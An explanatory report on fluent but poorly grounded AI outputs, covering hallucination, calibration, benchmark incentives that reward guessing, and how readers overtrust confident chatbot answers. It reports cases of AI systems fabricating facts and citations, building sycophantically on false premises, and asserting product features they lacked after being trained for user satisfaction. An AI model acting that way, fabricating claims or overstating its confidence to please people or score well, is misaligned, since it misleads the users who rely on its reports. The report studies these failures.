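# Institutional and epistemic effects of fluent but poorly grounded AI outputs

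## What is a fluent but poorly grounded output?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The text they produce is nearly always fluent, meaning well formed, coherent and confident in tone. Grounding is the link between a claim and the evidence for it, such as a source, a measurement or a proof. A model can write an equally confident paragraph whether the evidence for it is good, weak or absent. People now read such paragraphs in search results, medical advice, court filings and government reports, and often cannot tell from the wording how well the claims are supported.

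Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Eiffel Tower and the answer contains four claims:

- The tower opened in 1889. A link leads to the tower's official history, which gives that date.
- The climb to the top takes 1,665 steps. There is no source. The number is right, but when the user asks again a minute later, a different number comes back.
- The tower set off a worldwide movement of green architecture. A link leads to a real newspaper article about repainting the tower, which contains nothing about any such movement.
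- Iron expands in the heat, so the tower stands slightly taller in summer. The answer cites a journal article, complete with authors, volume and page numbers. No such article exists.

All four statements are equally fluent, and three are true. The exception is the one about green architecture, which *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) uses as an example of overclaiming. Only the opening date is both true and grounded. The step count is true by luck. The statement about iron is true, and any physics textbook would support it, but the article it cites is fabricated. A reader who checks only the facts will therefore miss the fabricated article, while one who checks only whether the links open will miss the false claim about green architecture.

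Real answers fail in the same ways. In December 2023, the search chatbot Bing was asked why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted, although he never had been. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) report in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that Bing conflated Johnson with Donald Trump, inventing a scandal and linking it to a genuine *Financial Times* story about the two men's separate troubles.

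### How a model writes an answer

The philosopher Fisher (2024) explains in simple terms how a language model generates text. During training on vast amounts of text, the model assigns each word a position along hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so that "dog" and "cat" are close together on some and far apart on others. Given the words "The dog barks at the", the model calculates which words are likely to come next. "Cat" and "postman" are both likely, and the model chooses between them partly at random. It then adds the chosen word and repeats the calculation.

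Predicting which words are likely to come next often produces true sentences. "The capital of France is Paris" appears in the training text far more often than the same sentence with "Berlin". But a sentence can be likely without being true. For something like the number of steps in a tower, several numbers may be about equally likely, and the model will usually produce one of them anyway.

Developers then train the model further on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or compare answers, and the training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. Wachter and colleagues point to evidence that, besides true answers, raters favour answers that sound assertive and ones that match what they already believe.

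Hallucination is the usual name for a plausible AI statement that is false or has no basis in the source material. A statement can meet only one of these conditions, either by accurately repeating an error in the source or by adding a true claim that the source doesn't contain.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. About 80% of the claims a well-calibrated speaker holds with 80% confidence should turn out to be right. A well-calibrated answer about the Eiffel Tower would have expressed confidence about the date and doubt about the steps. All four sentences had the same tone, so readers couldn't tell from it which claims were more likely to be right.

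### Bullshit

The best-known alternative to the term "hallucination" is "bullshit", which Frankfurt (2005) characterized in *On Bullshit*, an essay that first appeared in 1986, as essentially indifferent to how things really are. His example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers so that the audience will think him a patriot. The orator isn't trying to give them false beliefs about American history, and he hardly cares whether what he says is true. Bullshit therefore need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy but is still wrong because of how it was made. He thought bullshit a "greater enemy of the truth than lies are", since a liar at least pays attention to the facts.

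Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that chatbots produce bullshit, and Fisher sets out their case in her reply. They separate "hard" bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which needs only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that a chatbot without a mind has no concern for anything, so its output is at least soft bullshit.

Fisher thinks a lack of concern for truth is not enough to make something bullshit. The wind has no concern for truth either, but when it makes a sound like "shhh" in the trees, it is not bullshitting, because it is not saying anything. She instead bases her definition on the model's procedure rather than its attitudes. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a fact-seeking question without any step that assesses whether the content is true or false. Plain next-word prediction meets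 this definition, but a system that checks its draft against outside sources, or retrieves the answer from one, does not.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took another route and turned indifference into a number. For each statement they recorded *p*, the probability the model assigned to its being true when they posed it as a multiple-choice question, and *y*, which is 1 if the model's answer presented the statement as true and 0 if it presented it as false. Their index is

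BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where *r* is the correlation between the two. If claims follow the model's own probabilities, *r* is near +1 and the index near 0. If claims systematically reverse them, which is what lying would look like, *r* is near −1 and the index is again near 0. An index near 1 means the claims have come loose from the probabilities altogether. A false claim that follows a mistaken probability counts as an honest error.

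Liang and colleagues tested this on an AI shop assistant. A customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant's information about the cheapest product showed that the feature was present, showed that it was absent, or left the matter blank. Before training for immediate user satisfaction, one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed the product had the feature in 20.9% of the blank cases and 11.8% of the cases where it was absent. After training, those figures rose to 84.5% and 67.9%, and the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

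These models were small and are now old, the shop they were tested in was artificial, and a multiple-choice probability is only a proxy for belief. Still, the result counts somewhat against the view that chatbots are inherently indifferent to truth, because training changed how indifferent these models were.

### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues reject the word "bullshit" for a related reason. Companies give some weight to truth when they build their models, alongside helpfulness and other aims, so the output is not produced with complete indifference to truth. Wachter and colleagues prefer the term "careless speech". They attribute the carelessness to the companies' decisions rather than to the program, and therefore propose a legal duty for providers.

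The definition has two parts. The text must answer a factual question in a form that an average user would reasonably take as true. It must also have at least one of seven defects:

- factual errors or inventions;
- sources drawn from a single viewpoint;
- missing context;
- no sign of uncertainty;
- no references;
- references with no basis in the texts they name;
- inaccurate summaries of the texts they name.

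They consider subtle mistakes a greater danger than obvious inventions, because subtle mistakes get past experts as well as lay readers and accumulate over time. They cite a legal writer who asked ChatGPT about judicial ethics and got language resembling Rule 2.5(A) of a code of conduct under the heading of Rule 2.3. The writer could not decide whether this counted as hallucinating.

Wachter and colleagues argue that subtle errors do more harm, but they do not measure this. The closest measurement comes from the shop experiment, in which Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language hurt the user's eventual choice. After the ratings training, paltering (literally true statements that mislead by what they leave out) reduced users' benefit by 0.89 on the study's scale, compared with 0.53 for unverified claims. Before the training, the two did about equal harm. This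 result gives the argument some support, but it comes from a single simulated market.

"Careless speech" is too broad. Taken literally, "no references" would include a correct one-line answer to a simple question and much of what people tell each other at work. Wachter and colleagues accept that observers can reasonably disagree about whether a given output counts.

### Misinformation without intent

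*New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), a commentary in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, defines misinformation from the audience's perspective, as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever caused it. By this definition, hallucinations are a new kind of misinformation, with no belief or motive behind the particular falsehood. Researchers may therefore have to rethink remedies such as fact-checking, which they designed for messages from human sources. Shao suspects that fluency and an authoritative tone make hallucinations persuasive, but says this still needs testing.

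Li and colleagues instead broaden the word "hallucination" to include many of these outputs. Their taxonomy has seven categories and builds on an earlier technical survey.

| Kind of hallucination | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Contradicting known facts, inventing facts, or merging separate ones |
| Consistency | Departing from the user's instructions, from the supplied text, or from the answer's own logic |
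| Reference | Citing sources that do not exist, or crediting material to the wrong source |
| Sycophancy | Excessive praise, a flattering slant, a subservient tone |
| Consensus illusion | Giving one perspective as if everyone agreed |
| Oversimplification | Leaving out important detail, context or variation |
| Prompt sensitivity | Worse answers to badly spelled or informal questions, over-reassuring ones to emotional questions |

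The green architecture example falls under both factuality and reference, and the non-existent article on iron is a reference hallucination. The step count fits no category on the list, which covers visible defects, because it is accurate, cites nothing and contradicts nothing. The list also includes a subservient tone, which is irritating but may accompany a sound answer.

### Three hard cases

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day, and it answers four grams, the standard limit, without citing a source or checking the figure. The answer agrees with the evidence, so it is not misinformation, but it is careless speech because it lacks a reference. It is bullshit under Fisher's definition because nothing assessed it for truth, though Liang and colleagues' approach would treat it as sincere if the model assigned a high probability to four grams.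 This answer does the user no harm, but the same procedure applied to a rarer drug can produce a wrong dose in the same reassuring tone, and the user cannot tell the right answer from the wrong one. Whether the paracetamol answer counts as a failure depends on whether one is judging that answer or the habit of relying on answers like it.

A summary of a drug trial might correctly report that the drug lowered blood pressure but omit that the trial excluded people with kidney disease. "Careless speech" covers this case best, under missing context, and Li and colleagues also have a category for it. The misinformation account fits less well, because no sentence in the summary contradicts the evidence, even though the impression it leaves on a patient with kidney disease does. Shao leaves open when an AI simplification helps and when it distorts. Fisher's definition does not apply if the model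 worked from the trial report itself. Every summary leaves things out, and the same omission may be harmless to a specialist who knows the trial.

The last case is a false claim copied accurately from a bad source. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which places a machine-written answer above the search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao treats this as a model case of misinformation without intent. It is also careless speech because the claim is false, even though the citation was accurate. But it is not a hallucination if the term is limited to departures from a source.

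The bee claim had a source, but the source was a joke, so the claim had no grounding. Writers who classify ungrounded outputs as bullshit also disagree about cases like this. Fisher says her label does not apply when a system draws its content from sources rather than generating it freely, even if the sources are poor. Frankfurt is stricter and includes a person who mindlessly repeats someone else's statement with no regard for how things are. His version seems the better guide here because developers increasingly rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model fetches documents and writes its answer from them. A definition that exempts whatever the model fetched will miss many of the errors that remain.

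### Lying, sycophancy and disinformation

A false statement is not always a lie because, as Frankfurt puts it, a liar must think he knows what is true and shapes the lie around it. Most hallucinations show no sign of this. In the shop experiment, the model's claims became unrelated to its probabilities rather than consistently opposite to them.

Sycophancy is agreement or flattery aimed at pleasing the user. Its main sign is an answer that changes with the user's opinion even though the facts have not changed, so a sycophantic answer will be true whenever the user is right.

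Disinformation is deliberate falsehood, and the intent comes from a person. If a campaigner has a chatbot write a false story about an opponent and then posts it, the campaigner is spreading disinformation, even if a model produced the same text by accident for someone else.

Users can also prompt a falsehood without meaning to deceive anyone. In October 2023 Fisher tested ChatGPT by asking it to describe the time when John Major, another former prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such event. The response placed it at a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers present and Major emerging soaked and smiling. The story falls somewhere between hallucination and sycophancy, because her question assumed the fall had happened and ChatGPT built on that assumption. A month later the same prompt produced a reply that no record of the incident existed, although other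 users could still get the story.

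## Why do AI systems produce such outputs, and how often?

ChatGPT's story about John Major and the pond answered a question that assumed the fall had happened. Chatbots also invent answers to questions that contain no false assumption. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

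Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why the model didn't answer "I don't know." Learning from text produces errors of this kind even when the text contains none, and later training fails to remove them because developers care about tests that reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

A language model starts out as a "base model", which has learned only to imitate a large body of text. Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so having seen ten thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out another person's. Einstein's birthday appears in the text so often that models seldom get it wrong, but a less famous person's may appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or never.

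Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing writing with sorting. Suppose someone mixes valid statements from the training text with an equal number of random errors, and the task is to tell them apart. Any base model can serve as a sorter: look up the probability it gives to a statement, and count the statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that hardly ever wrote errors would have to give them very little probability, so it would also sort well. Where good sorting is impossible, then, the model must write errors:

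error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often statements above the threshold turn up in the model's output and how often they turn up in the training text. This is usually small as well, since a model with a large δ could improve its training score simply by scaling those probabilities up or down, and training tends to find such easy gains. If the sorting is no better than a coin toss, the sorting error rate is one half, and nearly everything the model writes on the subject will be wrong.

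To estimate how many facts are in this position, they use a method from Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species on the list, should expect about one in five of the next birds to belong to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. They also prove that a well-calibrated model can come close to this minimum.

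The theorem assumes error-free training text and a single way of stating each fact. Real text is messier, which should only raise the error rate. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, counted as a fact anything the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors directly, and it also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers.

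Neither version implies that every AI system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it combined a database of answers with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. But that system would imitate human text very poorly, and a base model learns only to imitate, so removing the errors is left to later training.

Besides sparse data, the way models receive text can cause errors. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three each time. Language models receive text in chunks (here something like D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one. Models also repeat errors in their training text and make mistakes on questions unlike anything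 in it.

### Tests that reward guessing

After training a base model, developers train it further to give useful answers, and they measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model is 30% sure of a birthday, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Even at 1% confidence, guessing scores better on average. So a model that answers "I don't know" when unsure will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but possibly less than for a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

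They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but that would put the break-even point at 67%.)

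| Confidence in the answer | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores 0 whether or not wrong answers are penalized. Without a penalty, answering always improves the expected score, but with the penalty, it does so only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Some human exams also penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

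Kalai and colleagues want this change in the mainstream benchmarks, because a few hallucination tests can't outweigh dozens of others that reward guessing. Their argument is theoretical, supported by the survey of benchmarks. It shows that developers who train for high scores have an incentive to build models that guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in any real model comes from that incentive.

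### Raters who like confident answers

Raters' preference for assertive answers reaches the chatbot through a reward model. People can't rate every answer, so a developer usually trains this second program to predict their ratings, then trains the chatbot to score well on it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. A chatbot trained with such a reward model will learn to sound confident.

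Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and finished versions of six open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They used a standard measure of calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The later training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the calibration error.

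This fits the explanation based on ratings but doesn't prove it, because later training combines several methods and the comparison can't separate their effects. The comparison does show that the base models were better calibrated. They contained some of the information about what a model is likely to get wrong, and training for helpful conversation damaged it.

### Real sources for unsupported claims

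Retrieval-augmented generation ought to help with rare facts, because a search can find a source, such as an obituary, that the model barely learned from. But the model still writes its answer by prediction. The retrieved passages make some sentences much more likely, but the basic procedure doesn't require a sentence to follow from the passage it cites. For example, the model can cite an article about repainting the Eiffel Tower for a claim about green architecture because both concern the tower. Legal research tools that search databases of real cases have also made errors.

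The point about grading also carries over. It makes no assumption about where a model's confidence comes from, so under the usual scoring a guess still beats an admission when the search finds nothing useful. OpenAI tests for a simple version of this failure. It gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final message fails to mention the problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra when both used their maximum reasoning effort. (A system card is the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

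### How overconfident are the models?

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues compared the confidence of 11 models with their accuracy, using a preregistered analysis. The six question sets covered general knowledge, science, logic, reading, detecting false answers, and lifespans. On multiple-choice questions, each model stated the probability that each option was correct. Average confidence in the favoured answer was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right.

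The 9-point gap is an average over very different tasks. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and when judging ready-made answers, about half of which were deliberately false. Nearly all the models were underconfident on the science and reading questions, which were easy for them. People show the same pattern. A likely reason is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

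The lifespan questions isolate this effect. Each model received a person's sex and current age, guessed their age at death, and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probabilities from US government life tables. The models gave their guesses a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0%.

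Models that reason before answering did far better on this task. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true odds averaged 0.94, against 0.48 for ordinary chat models. All the models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were fairly old by the time the study came out, so the 9-point figure doesn't measure the models of late 2026.

In June 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported another form of overconfidence in their six open models. They showed each model a question with a possible answer, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. A tendency to flatter the user would have raised confidence in the user's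 version instead.

The model's "own" answers included ones it would never have chosen, because the researchers supplied all four options in turn. The models were reacting to the answer's position in the conversation, so a simple remedy is to paste the model's answer back in as if the user had written it, and then ask how likely it is to be right. This improved calibration without any retraining, though the models were small by current standards.

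### Error rates in late 2026

At least one widely followed test now penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. When the company launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so they were wrong almost as often as they were right.

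Scores have risen quickly since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later led with 33, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On this harder version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. The first two columns of figures below come from Artificial Analysis, and the other two are calculated from them, so they are approximate.

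| Model | Right answers | Score | Wrong answers | Wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (harder version) | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 gets about one question in eight wrong, a third of GPT-5.5's rate. But the figures in the last column have improved more slowly, and when Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it declines or answers in part. Much of the progress has come from models answering more questions correctly, and less from their declining to answer when they would be wrong.

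Google's Gemini 4 models are at the other extreme. Artificial Analysis puts their figure for the last column at 4%, so they are wrong on at most 4% of all the questions. But a model can also get a low rate by knowing very little and declining to answer nearly everything. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the next lowest rate, at 8%. A useful comparison needs both the share of right answers and the share of wrong ones.

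Anthropic has reported the same trade-off in its models. Without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also wrote that it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which another model, Claude Opus 5, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

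OpenAI tests its models for factual errors on real conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged one. These cases are unusually difficult, so OpenAI warns that error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use. It reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged error.

OpenAI's launch announcement gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies that OpenAI changed these to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then later changed them back. The company told her that small variations between test runs are normal and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to her that the system card barely describes the internal hallucination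 test and omits even the number of questions. Astra's rate is lower than Sol's by about two thirds or more on either pair of figures, so the improvement is probably real. The exact rates are much less certain, and 4.2% on OpenAI's test isn't comparable to 12% on a quiz full of obscure facts.

### Is ungrounded text the normal state?

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes a model's answer as a walk through a network of words, in which each step depends on learned probabilities and the "conclusion" is merely where the walk stops. The paper argues that nothing inside the model distinguishes a true continuation from a false one, so ungrounded text is the "default operational state". On this account, an answer is grounded only when the probabilities happen to match the facts or when something outside the model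 adds a constraint. Larger models produce smoother, more convincing text, but the paper argues that they still generate it by the same kind of process.

They set out seven "fault lines" between human judgement and the output of a language model:

| Fault line | People | Language models, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social life | Start from text alone |
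| Parsing | Take in whole situations | Cut text into chunks |
| Experience | Use memories, intuitive physics and learned concepts | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and what might have been | Rely on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice doubt and can withhold judgement | Cannot monitor doubt and must always answer |
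| Value | Have something at stake in a judgement | Have nothing at stake |

"Epistemia" is a term for a condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluating a claim, so that readers feel they know something without having judged it.

The claim about metacognition is the easiest to test, and it looks wrong as stated. If nothing in a model separated likely truths from likely errors, base models would not be well calibrated on exam questions, and the Gemini 4 models could not decline so many of the questions they would otherwise get wrong. The 0.94 correlation on the lifespan task is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can state those odds using mortality rates, without monitoring itself. Quattrociocchi and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that "I'm not sure" is just another piece of predicted text. That may be true, but if the model produces it mostly when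 it would have been wrong, a user can still rely on it to some extent.

Their claim about scale is harder to judge because companies have changed the training and the reasoning procedure as well as the size of the models. Wrong answers have become much rarer, which counts against the idea that newer models are only more convincing, but the trend doesn't show what size alone would do. In the letter-counting example, DeepSeek-R1 got past a parsing problem by spelling out the word, which suggests that at least one fault line depends on the procedure and isn't a fixed limit. Kalai and colleagues also give little weight to the fact that models produce one word at a time, since people speak that way too.

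For their grounding fault line, Quattrociocchi and colleagues define grounding as contact with the world through perception, a different sense from the one in this report. A historian writing about the opening of the Eiffel Tower in 1889 has no such contact with the event and works from documents. The historian's date is grounded in this report's sense because the documents support it and someone can check them. A model's answer can meet the same standard, even though the model has no perceptual contact with the world.

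Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that Epistemia doesn't depend on error rates and persists when every answer is accurate. The figures above therefore don't count against the idea, but this makes it a claim that readers may stop evaluating what they read, which only evidence about readers can support. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reasonably worry that better models make this worse, since a person who rarely catches an error has less reason to keep looking.

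Mathematics offers the clearest example of an outside constraint. AI systems now write proofs in the language of Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. A model may produce a thousand bad attempts, all in the same confident style, before one passes. That proof is fully grounded, whether the model understood it or reached it by following associations between words. This fits what Quattrociocchi and colleagues say about outside mechanisms, but it also shows that an ungrounded "default" need not do much harm when a strict check follows.

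Lean checks only whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. People still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended, and Lean doesn't check any prose explanation the model adds. No program can check every claim in a news summary or a diagnosis this way.

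## How well do people judge fluent AI answers?

When no program can check a chatbot's answer, the reader has to notice the errors. Quattrociocchi and colleagues worried that readers would stop trying. Recent experiments on how well readers notice errors support part of that worry.

An older finding in psychology suggests why fluent AI answers are hard to judge. People tend to treat processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, as a sign of truth. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that stood out from the background and some in colours that were hard to read. People judged the legible statements true more often.

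Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

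A chatbot's answer is a machine's advice in easy-to-read prose, so both tendencies may apply at once. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close to separating them. They took questions that students had answered correctly, with about 95% confidence, and had an AI recommend the wrong answer. When the AI only stated the answer, 17% of students switched to it. When it discussed the question with them, 42% did. The text therefore mattered a good deal more than the bare recommendation, but the difference isn't purely an effect of easy reading, because a conversation also contains arguments and replies.

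### What readers think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to judge answers from three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers first measured each model's confidence. For an exam question, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter of its chosen answer. For a trivia question, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true".

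People did not see these numbers. They read the question, the answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

The calibration gap is the difference between how reliable readers think a model's answers are and the model's own confidence in them. When people read GPT-3.5's explanations, their confidence in its answers differed from the answers' actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. The models' own confidence was much closer to their accuracy. On exam questions, people mostly erred by trusting the answers too much.

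The discrimination gap concerns how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a person gives more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who can't tell them apart scores 0.5, and someone who always can scores 1.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
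| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at judging the answers, and those who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better than the rest. The models contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. Each opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and they ranged from a bare nine-word statement to a paragraph of roughly 60 to 115 words. Readers had less confidence in the hesitant answers, as one would hope. But they also had more confidence in the longer ones, even though length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning.

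One remedy is to match the wording to the model's confidence, so that it writes "I am not sure" when its confidence is low. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the judgements in which the wording already matched. Both gaps narrowed, but people's own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, because people could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Outside an experiment, readers can look up an answer they know is doubtful, so the remedy may help more than this result suggests.

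All three models are long out of date, and the researchers picked unusually hard questions, of which the models got only 50% to 63% right. Still, models' discrimination scores seem to have changed little. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published scores for factual questions and finds that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, a model with a score of 0.71 would have to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by declining doubtful questions.

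Matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence also works only if that confidence is accurate, and Michael and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was higher than their accuracy. Readers may also misunderstand expressions of confidence. In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), labels showing high or low confidence changed people's trust only slightly. Some users took the label as the probability that the answer was correct, others as agreement among sources, and others as proof that the AI had already checked the answer.

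### Confident wording in other languages

A hedge that discourages people from relying on an AI's answer in English may not do so in other languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, in both that language and English. Each person saw a difficult geography question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. People relied on replies with confident openings about 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

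GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do. But these speakers also gave hedges less weight when they read them in Japanese, so the extra hedging did little to make the Japanese answers safer.

Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of people relying on confidently worded wrong answers from GPT-4o. They multiplied how often people relied on confident wording by how often GPT-4o's confidently worded exam answers were wrong, which gave 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. They did not observe these rates directly, and their calculation assumes that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. It also combines reliance measured on geography questions with errors measured on exam questions.

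Chatbots seldom say how confident they are unless someone asks. According to earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite, people rely on answers that don't mention confidence even more than on emphatic ones.

### Following a wrong answer

Trusting an answer too much does harm only if people act on it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured whether they do in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. The experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

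Some participants worked on the puzzle alone, while others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in the same confident tone either way.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, with 359 people, those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, which the paper reports as a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When people did consult the chatbot, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

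Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. In their study, access to a chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, and those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

The puzzles explain some of this. Many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer unaided, so a person who "followed" it may have just made the usual mistake. The 80% figure therefore overstates how many people the chatbot misled. A better measure is how far accuracy fell below that of people working alone. The usual mistake can't explain the result from Jones and colleagues, because their students gave up right answers they had been sure of.

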